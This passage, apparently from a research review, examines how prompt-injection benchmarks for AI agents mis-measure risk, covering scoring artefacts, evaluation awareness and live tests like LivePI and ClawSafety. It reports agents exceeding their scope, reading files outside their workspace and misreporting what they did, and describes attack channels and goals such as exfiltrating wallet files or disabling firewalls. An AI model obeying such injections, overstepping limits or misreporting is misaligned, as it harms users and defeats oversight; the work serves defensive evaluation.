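Treating the rows as independent would make the result look far too precise. For a measured rate of 10%, the usual 95% margin of error is about ±0.6 percentage points with 10,200 independent trials and ±4.4 points with 180. Even the ±4.4-point margin is too narrow, because the 180 requests share 15 tasks. The rate can also be wrong, because a request with 162 copies counts almost 15 times as much as one with 11.

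Repetition is useful when an agent's behaviour varies between runs. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi and colleagues) recommends running agents several times on each task and reporting the variation and the worst case as well as the average. Repeated runs show how reliable an agent is on that task, but they don't add new tasks or attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly distinguishes between repeated answers and repeated experiments when testing attempts to get a model to break its own rules. It counts generating 100 answers to each request as one experiment, not 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

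### Which way each artefact pushes the result

| Artefact | Mechanism | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Forced attacker tools | The test adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan and counts its use | Attack success too high |
| Overwritten information | The attack text replaces something the user's task needs | Utility under attack too low |
| Overly strict task scoring | An extra action makes a completed task count as failed | Utility under attack too low |
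| Easily recognised attacks | A simple filter catches the fixed wording | Defence looks too strong |
| Failed delivery | The agent never reads the attack text | Attack success usually too low |
| Scoring by tool name | Legitimate use of a tool counts as obedience | Attack success too high |
| Missing files | The test blames the defence for tasks that can't be done | Defence looks too obstructive |
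| Treatment leakage | The condition's label helps to decide the score | Effect of the attack too large |
| Invalid output counted as resistance | The agent can't make a valid tool call | Attack success too low |
| Repeats counted as independent | Copies of one request count as separate evidence | Margin of error too narrow; the rate can move either way |

These errors can partly cancel out. For example, failed delivery lowers the measured attack success rate, while scoring by tool name raises it. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a test works.

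### Checks before and after a run

The first check is whether the attack reaches the agent. Shaw's program won't start if the location chosen for the attack doesn't exist or if the user's task would never lead the agent there. *MetaPI* also checks during the run, because an agent may take a route the tester didn't expect. It reports attack success both including and excluding attacks that never reached the agent.

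The user's task also has to remain possible. *MetaPI* rejects an attack if inserting it would remove a value that the task needs. It then runs each task with the same defence but without the attack, to see whether the agent could have completed it. This run can also expose a scoring rule that counts an attack as successful when no attack text is present, and *MetaPI* excludes such cases. For example, every successful food delivery task in VitaBench, a customer-service test, involves creating and paying for an order, so an attack that only has to trigger a payment would appear to succeed even if it were never inserted.

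Scoring should depend on the harmful effect. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) checks the arguments of tool calls and the content of emails, and scores the attack separately from the user's task. When only a language model can judge the wording, the judge receives just the relevant field, such as the body of an email, and the verdict is the majority of three answers. Ahmed and Abbas require more evidence to count a data leak. The agent must have read the protected note and sent an unauthorised message whose content matches it. *MetaPI* is less strict, because it counts any harmful tool call the agent requests, even if the call never runs.

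The tester also has to decide whose wishes an action violates. Under the rule in *MetaPI*, a supplier who raises the price on its own invoice hasn't carried out an injection attack, because it has the authority to set that price. A job applicant whose CV tells a recruiting agent to hire them has carried one out, because applicants don't make hiring decisions. A language model applies this rule, and attacks stay in the test when it can't reach a verdict, so some doubtful cases probably remain.

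Ahmed and Abbas propose detecting treatment leakage by rescoring the same run record with only its condition label changed. If the result changes, the scoring rule is invalid. In their original data, relabeling changed 31 results. Their code had passed its ordinary tests because those tests contained the same mistaken assumption as the scoring rule.

All of these checks depend on complete records. The benchmark that Shaw audited had saved only percentages, so readers of the results could not see its other faults. Shaw's version saves the environment, every tool call with its arguments and result, every decision by a defence, and the agent's final answer. With these records, a tester can correct a bad scoring rule without running the agent again, but has to repeat the trial if the attack text never reached the agent. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that the monitoring should run outside the agent's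 environment.

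## Do agents notice that they are being tested, and does it change the result?

The psychologist Martin Orne gave people stacks of sums and told them to tear up each sheet as soon as they had finished it. Many carried on for hours because they assumed that the experimenter had a reason for asking. In a 1962 paper, Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which subjects infer what the experimenter expects, and argued that subjects often act on them to be helpful. An attack test can have a similar problem, even if every attack reaches the agent and the scoring is correct, because the agent may recognise that the situation is staged and behave differently from how it would in real use.

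Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the agent states it. Orne's subjects knew they were in an experiment and only had to guess its purpose, while an agent also has to work out that it is being tested. People who guess the purpose often try to help the experimenter, but an agent's response depends on its training, and it may guess the purpose wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction. In an injection test, that mistake could lead an agent to obey the attacker.

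*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers the closest parallel to Orne's helpful subject. In the model GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. Models may therefore notice tests partly because they attend to what people want.

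### Cues that give a test away

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) lists cues that agents noticed during the development of an injection test. In the test, an agent runs the life support of a simulated lunar habitat, and the attacker can only add text to the telemetry the agent reads. In early runs, agents pointed to placeholder names for the crew, a clock that showed the same time for two successive readings, and equipment that read zero because the plant had never run. One agent identified the simulator from its sensor names. Another read files outside its workspace, found the attack labelled as test material and refused it. Habdank corrected these faults and left that last episode out of the results.

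*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists evaluation jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal messages as cues that a model is being tested. Injection tests may have others, such as a nearly empty mailbox, addresses at example domains, or tasks that have been public for years. These are guesses based on how the tests are built, but agents do sometimes recognise a public benchmark.

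Agents may also recognise a test from the form of the attack. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added several kinds of hazard to ordinary app tasks and ran 16 models on them. When someone other than the user, such as a contact sending an email, asked for a change to the task, the models failed an average of 42.2% of the tasks they had otherwise passed. Instructions planted in a record, telling the agent to do something outside the task, caused fewer failures. The results don't show whether this was because the models recognised the planted instructions as part of a test, had learned to resist them, or found the contact's request more legitimate.

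### Can models tell tests from real use?

Models can often distinguish tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests, 98 of which showed an agent using tools, and 333 from real use, 145 of which did. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to assess the model. Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for each model.

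Li and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. They also cite an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

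Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on how well a model would detect a test unprompted, because a test is easier to notice when reading a finished transcript than when doing a task, and because the question itself suggests that there may be a test. The scores also partly reflect writing style. In a separate experiment on real-use transcripts, the models wrongly labelled as tests 41% of those written by Claude Opus 4.5, 53% of those written by GPT and 60% of those written by Gemini.

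*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information affects what the models do.

### Counting awareness in transcripts

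Researchers often count unprompted awareness of being tested by searching what the agent wrote. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models command-line jobs with a tempting shortcut that was usually against the rules. A broad word search flagged 103 of 1,680 transcripts, and a strict one flagged 12. They reviewed the 103 broad hits and counted 11 clear cases, or 0.65% of all transcripts. Most of the other hits were ordinary remarks about monitoring, validation or simulated services.

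In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in simulated workplaces but measured awareness of being tested only where they had consistent access to the model's reasoning. For the Claude 4.5 models, which had the highest rates, they also measured how 12 features of the setting affected stated awareness. A conflict between the AI's goals and the humans' goals, which the team expected to look like a test, at most doubled the odds of stated awareness, for example by raising its probability from 33% to 50%. Removing one obvious cue may therefore leave much of the awareness in place.

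These counts are lower limits, because an agent can recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues note that models without a reasoning stage mention tests in under 1% of runs, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware. Some developers return only a summary of the reasoning or none at all. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its count of "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The card also reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, so its silence is weaker evidence that it is unaware of a test.

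How often agents appear to notice a test can also depend on which text the tester searches. After Habdank's corrections, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three of the agents' reports across 672 episodes. But in 54 of 72 episodes, Grok 4.7 used such words in its reasoning before the attack arrived. A tester who read only the reports would have concluded that the corrections had worked. The word search may also overcount, since an agent can use "simulation" when reasoning about how the plant works.

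### When awareness biases a result

Awareness biases a test only if it is more common in the test than in real use and also changes what the agent does. If its effect is the same in both settings,

measured rate − real rate = (awareness in test − awareness in real use) × (success when aware − success when unaware).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent suspects a test in 60% of test runs and 20% of real runs. Attacks succeed 2% of the time when it is suspicious and 7% when it isn't. The success rate is 4% in the test and 6% in real use, so the test understates the risk. If suspicion instead makes the agent treat the harm as unreal, the 2% and 7% might be reversed. The success rate would then be 5% in the test and 3% in real use, so the test would overstate the risk.

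The formula also shows why some suspicion does not distort the measurement. If the attack text itself makes the agent suspect a test, it should do the same on a real web page. The difference in awareness between the test and real use comes from the rest of the test environment, such as the placeholder names and the empty mailbox.

### Evidence from other safety tests

*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, supports the view that tests understate risk. In episodes with a hazardous task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when it suspected a test and 39% of the time when it did not. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But in one episode, a model that suspected a test considered refusing, decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

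Whether a model complies with a harmful request may depend more on the kind of test it suspects than on whether it suspects one at all. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. The model complied 57.3% of the time on average when its reasoning described a test of its abilities, compared with 25.2% when it described a test of its safety limits. This correlation may not be causal, since some requests may both look like safety tests and be easier to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted such descriptions into the model's reasoning, but the paper contradicts itself about which kind increased compliance.

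There is also evidence of the opposite bias, in which tests overstate misbehavior. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of a real security incident, GLM 5.2 inferred that its task was an artificial capability test and tried creative methods outside its permitted scope. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. The less realistic tests had overstated sabotage, although the nudges may have caused this rather than the lack of realism.

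Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested could give stronger evidence, but only if the method doesn't affect behaviour in other ways. Some researchers do this by steering, adding a pattern to the model's internal activations to suppress the idea of a test. Several teams have found that this changes safety-related behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the added pattern may also affect refusal directly. A further intervention partly restored refusals while stated awareness stayed low, so at least some of the fall in refusals didn't depend on stated awareness.

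The wording also matters when testers tell a model about its situation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

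### The evidence from injection tests

None of those behavioural results comes from an injection test. Habdank's study includes an injection test and also measures awareness, but it shows no clear effect in either direction. Each episode lasted up to 24 shifts, and the attack began in the seventh. The system prompt presented the attacker's channel in one of four ways: as a trusted source of assignments, as messages from a peer, as unverified text, or as text whose status the agent had to judge. The table covers the trusted and peer versions.

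| Model | Mentioned a simulation before the attack | Shut down life support, trusted channel | Shut down life support, peer channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6 of 84 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | 54 of 72 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 74 | 1 of 12 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol and Astra | 15 of 102 | 0 of 21 | – |

Habdank used two versions of the system prompt, and all these figures come from the longer one. The first column covers every episode with that prompt and recorded reasoning, including those with other channels or attacks. Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation in five of the six trusted-channel episodes and five of the six peer-channel episodes. It shut down life support in all of the trusted-channel episodes and none of the peer-channel ones, so the channel made the difference. Mentioning a simulation didn't prevent the attack from working. But Grok 4.7 mentioned one in most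 episodes, so there were too few others to show what it would have done without that suspicion.

The attack on the Grok models also included the claim that the habitat was a rehearsal and that the agent had to switch off life support to pass. An agent that already thought the habitat was simulated might have found this easier to believe. Habdank raises the possibility that the attack exploited evaluation awareness, but did not test this. If it did, suspecting a test would have helped the attacker, whereas the agent that found the attack labelled as test material used that knowledge to refuse.

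The direction of any effect from test awareness matters most when measured attack success rates are very low. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks in its automated tests, so 0.21% succeeded. If the success rate in real use were one percentage point higher, it would be nearly six times the measured rate. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's card that evaluation awareness limits its alignment results, but that doesn't show whether awareness affected the injection result.

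### An experiment that could settle the direction

The experiment would start with tasks from real use. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), summarising tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code and running them in its test environment. This helps separate suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task.

A tester could build two versions of each task, one with realistic names, addresses and clock times and one with obvious placeholders. The attack text, its location and the user's request would stay the same. Both versions should contain about the same amount of text, because a fuller mailbox could make the attack less prominent as well as look more realistic. The tester would assign runs to the two versions at random, confirm that the agent read the attack, and run both versions without an attack to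 check that the agent could do the task.

To check that the cues had changed awareness, the tester could count how often the agent says it suspects a test. The tester could also show a separate copy of the model the transcript up to just before the attack and ask whether it looks like a test, because asking the agent during the task would give it a new cue. Further runs could add a sentence telling the agent that it is or isn't being evaluated, with a neutral sentence of the same length for comparison.

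Tests with those cues would understate the risk for that agent if attacks succeeded less often in the version with placeholders, and overstate it if they succeeded more often. If awareness changed but the success rate stayed the same, the cues would matter little. The answer could differ between models and between attacker goals, since an agent may treat a fake payment as harmless but still refuse to leak a password.

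The experiment would need about 1,500 independent runs of each version to detect a difference between attack success rates of 5% and 3%, given the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 0.4% and 0.2%, it would need about 12,000 runs of each. A tester would therefore do better to begin with attacks that succeed fairly often, even though a small bias matters most for the most resistant agents.

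## Does testing in a live deployment solve the problem?

A tester can avoid placeholder names and stopped clocks by attacking a working agent that has real accounts. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) did this with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, chat apps and files. They installed it on a rented virtual server and gave it a Gmail inbox, accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a browser, a command line and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The team controlled all the accounts, but the services were real.

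### What LivePI tested

The attacker wanted the agent to do one of five things: email out wallet files, switch off the server's firewall and automatic updates, download and run a script, forward a summary of the inbox, or send a tiny payment. The attack could arrive through a group chat on any of the three chat services, an email, a to-do list stored on the server, a public code package, or a tutorial on the text- and code-sharing site GitHub Gist.

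Twelve attack techniques, seven surfaces and five goals give 420 possible combinations, but many make no sense. Zhao and colleagues ran 169 of them. The three chat services each had one direct message per goal, for a total of 15 cases. Email, the to-do list and the tutorial each had ten templates per goal, for a total of 150. The code package had the remaining four.

An attack succeeded if the planted content influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. GPT-5.3 judged the transcripts, and the team also checked sent emails, payment records and the firewall where the goal left such traces. These are the attack success rates:

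| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| To-do list on the server | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code package | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gist tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

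The user's request may have raised the attack success rates for the to-do list. The user asked the agent to review the list and complete its items in order, so an agent that obeyed an attack in the list was partly doing what its user had asked. A user who asked only for a summary would probably have been safer. But the request can't be the whole explanation, because the user also told the agent to follow the setup steps in the tutorial, and attacks there never worked on four of the five models.

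### Why every group-chat attack succeeded

In the group-chat cases, the attacker was a member of the same group as the agent, mentioned it by name and told it what to do. All 15 messages worked on all five models (75 of 75 trials). The attacker didn't have to wait for the user to start a task. These attacks are closer to a stranger giving the agent orders than to indirect prompt injection.

Agent software labels each message it passes to the model with a role, such as "user" or "tool result", and developers train models to give tool results less weight. Zhao and colleagues read OpenClaw's code and found that it gave every group member's messages the same user role as the owner's, while it labelled emails, files and web pages as tool results. The model therefore had no reliable way to tell a stranger's order from its owner's. The content of the order may not have helped, since an owner might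 well ask for an inbox summary or a small payment.

A test of the model alone would probably have missed this. Such a test usually puts the attack in a tool result, and Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed only one of the 50 emails that reached it that way. Replacing the model wouldn't have helped, since all five models failed completely.

Zhao and colleagues call the role label one main cause, but they didn't measure its effect separately. The chat messages also had their own direct wording, so both the text and its location differed. Sending the same messages with only the role label changed would show how much the label matters.

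The result also depends on OpenClaw's group policy setting. The team left it at "open", which lets anyone in a group give the agent orders, and they describe this as the default. In OpenClaw's documentation, *Groups* and *Security* both give the default as an allowlist, and according to *Groups*, OpenClaw ignores group messages if the list is empty. The tested version may have differed from the documentation, but an allowlist would have blocked the stranger's message before it reached the model.

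OpenClaw's *Security trust model* also rules out sharing one agent among people who don't trust each other, because everyone who can message the agent shares its authority to use tools. The 100% figure therefore applies to an agent that its owner has opened to strangers. It could also apply to an agent with an allowlist if an attacker took over a listed account.

OpenClaw had a similar fault earlier. GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026), a security advisory from February, describes how the software stored messages between two of the agent's own sessions in the user's role. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.13. Zhao and colleagues tested the later version 2026.3.24, so the fix had not covered group chats, which shows why each route by which text reaches the model needs its own test.

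The group-chat fault was in OpenClaw's own code, so connecting the same software to an imitation chat service instead of a real WhatsApp account would probably have exposed it too. A benchmark that replaces OpenClaw with its own simple agent program could not have found the fault, however realistic the messages were.

### How the total depends on the mix of channels

Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 of the 169 cases, or 10.7%. Fifteen of those failures were in group chat. In the 154 cases outside group chat, it failed 3 times, or 1.9%. Someone whose agent is in no group chats would overestimate the risk more than fivefold by relying on the published overall rate.

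Any total of this kind is a weighted sum:

total rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where rᵢ is the attack success rate on channel i, wᵢ is that channel's share of the cases, and the shares add up to 1. In LivePI, email has a weight of 50/169, or about 30%, and group chat has 15/169, or about 9%. These weights come from the number of templates the team used. Email had ten per goal and each chat service had one, which has nothing to do with how often attackers use either.

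The same results give very different totals under other weights:

| Weighting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Without group chat | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| All seven surfaces equal | 50.3% | 59.7% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |

The gap between models also changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is 2.8 times Claude's in the published results, nearly 12 times when group chat is excluded, and 1.3 times when each surface is weighted equally.

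The order of the models can also change. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest rate on email (20%) and GLM-5 had the highest on the to-do list (50%). Suppose an agent meets attacks only in email and local documents. If e is the share that arrives by email, the two totals are

GPT-5.3-Codex: 20e + 34(1 − e)
GLM-5: 6e + 50(1 − e)

The two models are equally safe when email carries about 53% of the attacks. GLM-5 is safer above that share, and GPT-5.3-Codex is safer below it. The crossover is uncertain because the email rates rest on ten successful attacks for one model and three for the other.

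To estimate the share of real attacks that succeed, each channel should be weighted by its share of the attacks an agent actually meets. Records of ordinary use can supply part of this information. *RealClawBench* (2026) builds its tasks from real OpenClaw sessions, which can show what users ask for and which tools the agent uses, but not where attackers will plant text.

### The same model in different agent software

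The group-chat fault made all five models fail in the same way. Software can also change how often a single model resists an attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) put malicious setup instructions in a code repository and ran the same Claude Opus model on it in two coding agents. The model detected the attack in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but in 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. If the choice of agent made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times.

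The paper attributes the gap to a checkpoint in Claude Code that lets the model act on its suspicions before a command runs, whereas Copilot CLI runs the command and then reports. Copilot CLI did better on another version of the attack, and the paper credits its security-oriented prompt for this.

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question on a larger scale, in a sandbox that recorded outgoing actions and blocked their effects. The benchmark has 120 cases, eight for each combination of three attack channels and five kinds of work (software, finance, healthcare, law and computer operations). The channels are a skill file (instructions that the agent treats as its operating procedures), an email that seems to come from a colleague, and a web page. Each case has a workspace of 50 to 60 files and a conversation of 64 turns, and the agent encounters the attack at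 around turn 46.

On OpenClaw, total attack success ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet on Nanobot, a lightweight alternative, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's more restricted version of OpenClaw:

| Software, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skill file | Email | Web page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
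| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

Skill files were the most dangerous channel on OpenClaw, and emails were the most dangerous on Nanobot. This is weaker evidence than the coding comparison. A rate of 33.3% is impossible with 40 cases per channel, since it would need 13⅓ successes. Every figure in the Nanobot and NemoClaw rows fits 24 cases per channel, which would be three of the five kinds of work. If so, the rows compare different sets of cases. The mix of work could then explain part of the difference, because attacks in computer operations succeeded nearly twice as often as those in legal work. With so few cases, an 8.6-point gap in the total could also be chance.

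Some attacks in ClawSafety required a lot of access. Planting a skill file, for example, means writing to the agent's own instruction folder. Emails with a false bank routing number failed when the agent's other files contradicted them, but worked once the researchers had put the number in five places, including meeting notes and an audit record. An attacker who can only send email couldn't do that, and the benchmark's own threat model limits the attacker to one channel.

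A sandbox can still show which details of a workspace matter. In eight cases with Sonnet, the agent leaked all 40 planted secrets when the workspace referred to colleagues by name, but only 19 when job titles replaced the names. Wei and colleagues think the agent leaked less because it could no longer match the email's sender to a person in the files. A tester who left out the names would have measured about half as much leakage, even though the agent was no safer.

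### Defences that fail when the task is open-ended

A realistic attack can also be paired with a task that is too simple. *AgentDyn* argues that this has made many defences look better than they are. In a typical AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the agent can plan every step before opening it. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. The files also contain few legitimate instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction that doesn't come from the user.

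AgentDyn has 60 tasks in which neither shortcut works. For example, a shop emails the agent a one-time code, which the agent must fetch to finish the purchase. The tasks cover shopping, managing projects on GitHub and everyday errands. They average 7.1 steps across about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. Pairing them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. The environment is simulated, but a website can respond to a form by emailing the agent, and attacks on web pages appear only in adverts.

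With GPT-4o as the agent, except in the last row, these were some of the results:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards tool results it flags | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | Filters tool results it flags | 0% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the allowed tools in advance | 8.3% | 4.2% |
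| CaMeL | Writes the plan as a program in advance | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance, then checks any changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | A different model, trained to resist | 55.0% | 9.0% |

The defences that blocked nearly all the attacks also kept agents from completing most of their tasks. Tool Filter tended to remove tools that looked unnecessary at the start but were needed later. ProtectAI couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Meta SecAlign offered the best balance between blocking attacks and completing tasks, though attacks against it succeeded 9.0% of the time, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo.

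A defence may also not be worth using if the model already resists the attacks. Without a defence, GPT-5.1 completed 61.7% of the tasks, and 5.0% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 1.7% of its tasks. A defence might be more worthwhile against stronger attacks than these fixed templates.

AgentDyn's mix of tasks is also a choice. Every task requires the agent to change its plan, so CaMeL's 0% doesn't mean it would be useless to someone who mostly pays known bills. A defence that let an agent complete 70% of fixed tasks and no open-ended ones would score about 66% on AgentDojo's mix, 35% on an even mix and 0% on AgentDyn's. The benchmark also instructs agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, which keeps the runs going but removes a safeguard that some real users would have.

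Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence in their live set-up. It scanned incoming text for suspicious phrases and checked each tool call against a set of rules, then allowed the call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, attack success fell from 27.2% to 0%. But the team had written seven of the rules for this benchmark, covering wallets, firewalls, email and other resources that the attacks targeted. They therefore don't claim that the defence offers general protection, and testing it on real accounts doesn't make the result more general. The 0% figure also rests on the assumption that the reviewer would refuse every malicious call.

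On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls. This low rate may understate the disruption, because a task may depend on an interrupted call, and the team didn't report how many tasks the agent completed. Many of the tools in those tasks also fell outside the seven special rules, so an agent that handles more sensitive material could face more interruptions.

### What a live test costs

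Live cases take work to set up, and LivePI has only four for code packages. Four successful attacks in four trials are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 100%. For Claude, where two of the four attacks succeeded, the range is 7% to 93%. Zhao and colleagues treat these results as a warning of severe failures, not as an estimate of how common they are. Even Claude's result on the to-do list, where none of 50 attacks succeeded, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 50 cases share ten templates.

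The published rates also come from a single run of each case, so they don't show whether an agent that resists once would give in on the next attempt. Wei and colleagues ran each case three times but reported the majority result. This counts an attack that worked once in three runs as a failure, even though an attacker who can send three emails needs only one to work.

Using a model to judge the transcripts makes the results less certain. LivePI's judge, GPT-5.3, belongs to the same family as one of the models it assessed. It was also instructed to count an attack as successful if the agent took concrete steps towards the harmful action, while the paper's definition requires the attacker's goal to be achieved. The judge gave a separate verdict on whether the goal was achieved, so the published rates fit the definition only if an attack also needed that verdict to count as successful. Checking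 the mailbox, wallet and firewall is more reliable, and live tests suit these checks because the effects are real.

Real services also change between tests. Gmail's spam filter may be different or a new version of OpenClaw may be out by the time a second model is tested, so a difference between the models' results might come from the date of the test. A later team can't recreate the old conditions either. A simulated mailbox stays the same for everyone, but it gradually becomes less like the real one. Researchers can repeat the process behind *RealClawBench* on newer sessions, which keeps the tasks current but makes scores from different releases harder to compare.

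Testers also have a duty to people outside the experiment. LivePI put malicious text in a public tutorial and malicious code in a public package, where a stranger's agent could have found them. Zhao and colleagues used accounts they controlled, limited the money at stake and deleted the tutorials after the runs. Such precautions make a test less realistic. An agent that sends a tiny payment might still question a large one, and it could infer from a nearly empty wallet that it is being tested. In a sandbox, testers can give attacks more harmful goals. Some of ClawSafety's attacks, for example, try to get the agent to delete production files.

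Live tests are often better at finding new kinds of failure than at measuring how often failures occur. Wei and colleagues describe *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which 20 AI researchers tried to mislead OpenClaw agents that had real Discord and ProtonMail accounts. The study produced 11 case studies, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners and agents whose reports didn't match what they had done. Wei and colleagues used these cases to guide the design of their own benchmark, which could repeat the attacks under controlled conditions.

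Zhao and colleagues think their live accounts make LivePI more realistic than a pure simulation, but that it is "not a substitute for longitudinal deployment measurement" across different organisations. LivePI tested one installation with one group policy and one set of tools. Organisations differ in who can message the agent, which actions need approval and which files it opens, all of which can change the result. Following agents in several organisations over months would show how common each setup is and how often attacks arrive through each channel.

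## How do test attacks compare with those found on the web and in real incidents?

Following agents for months in many organisations would be slow and expensive. Searching for text that attackers have already planted is a cheaper way to learn what they do. It also helps to estimate how often an attack is present, which test scores do not measure.

### Searching 1.2 billion web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) used a program to search 1.2 billion web pages from 24.8 million sites for 3,963 injection phrases. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The researchers collected typical phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, from research papers and industry reports, then added variations in wording.

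The search returned 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers labelled similar matches in groups and checked the rest one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million.

An agent that opened ten random pages per task would meet one of these injections in about one task in 12,000, but agents don't choose pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and millionth in popularity. Job-listing and shopping sites had higher rates, even among popular sites, so a shopping agent may meet more injections than an agent opening random pages would.

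### Who planted the text, and where

Khodayari's team also worked out who had written each injection in Common Crawl:

| Who wrote it | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone supplying content, such as a job advert | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, in a comment or post | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Users wrote only 1.8% of the injections, but these appeared on 81 of the 285 affected sites (28%). A site operator can add the same line to every page with one change to the server, while a commenter has to post each time. WASP's attacker is a commenter, so the relevant comparison is with user-written injections, which appeared on 127 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in ten million.

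To collect more examples, the team queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. The extra cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team searched for them specifically, but the figures below include them.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. About half of all injections were in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends ahead of a page. An agent that works from the page's text or a screenshot would never receive those headers. Other injections used tiny text or text in the background colour, and the team could confirm only 236 as visible to a person. In BrowseSafe-Bench, by contrast, more than half of the malicious test pages had the attack in visible text.

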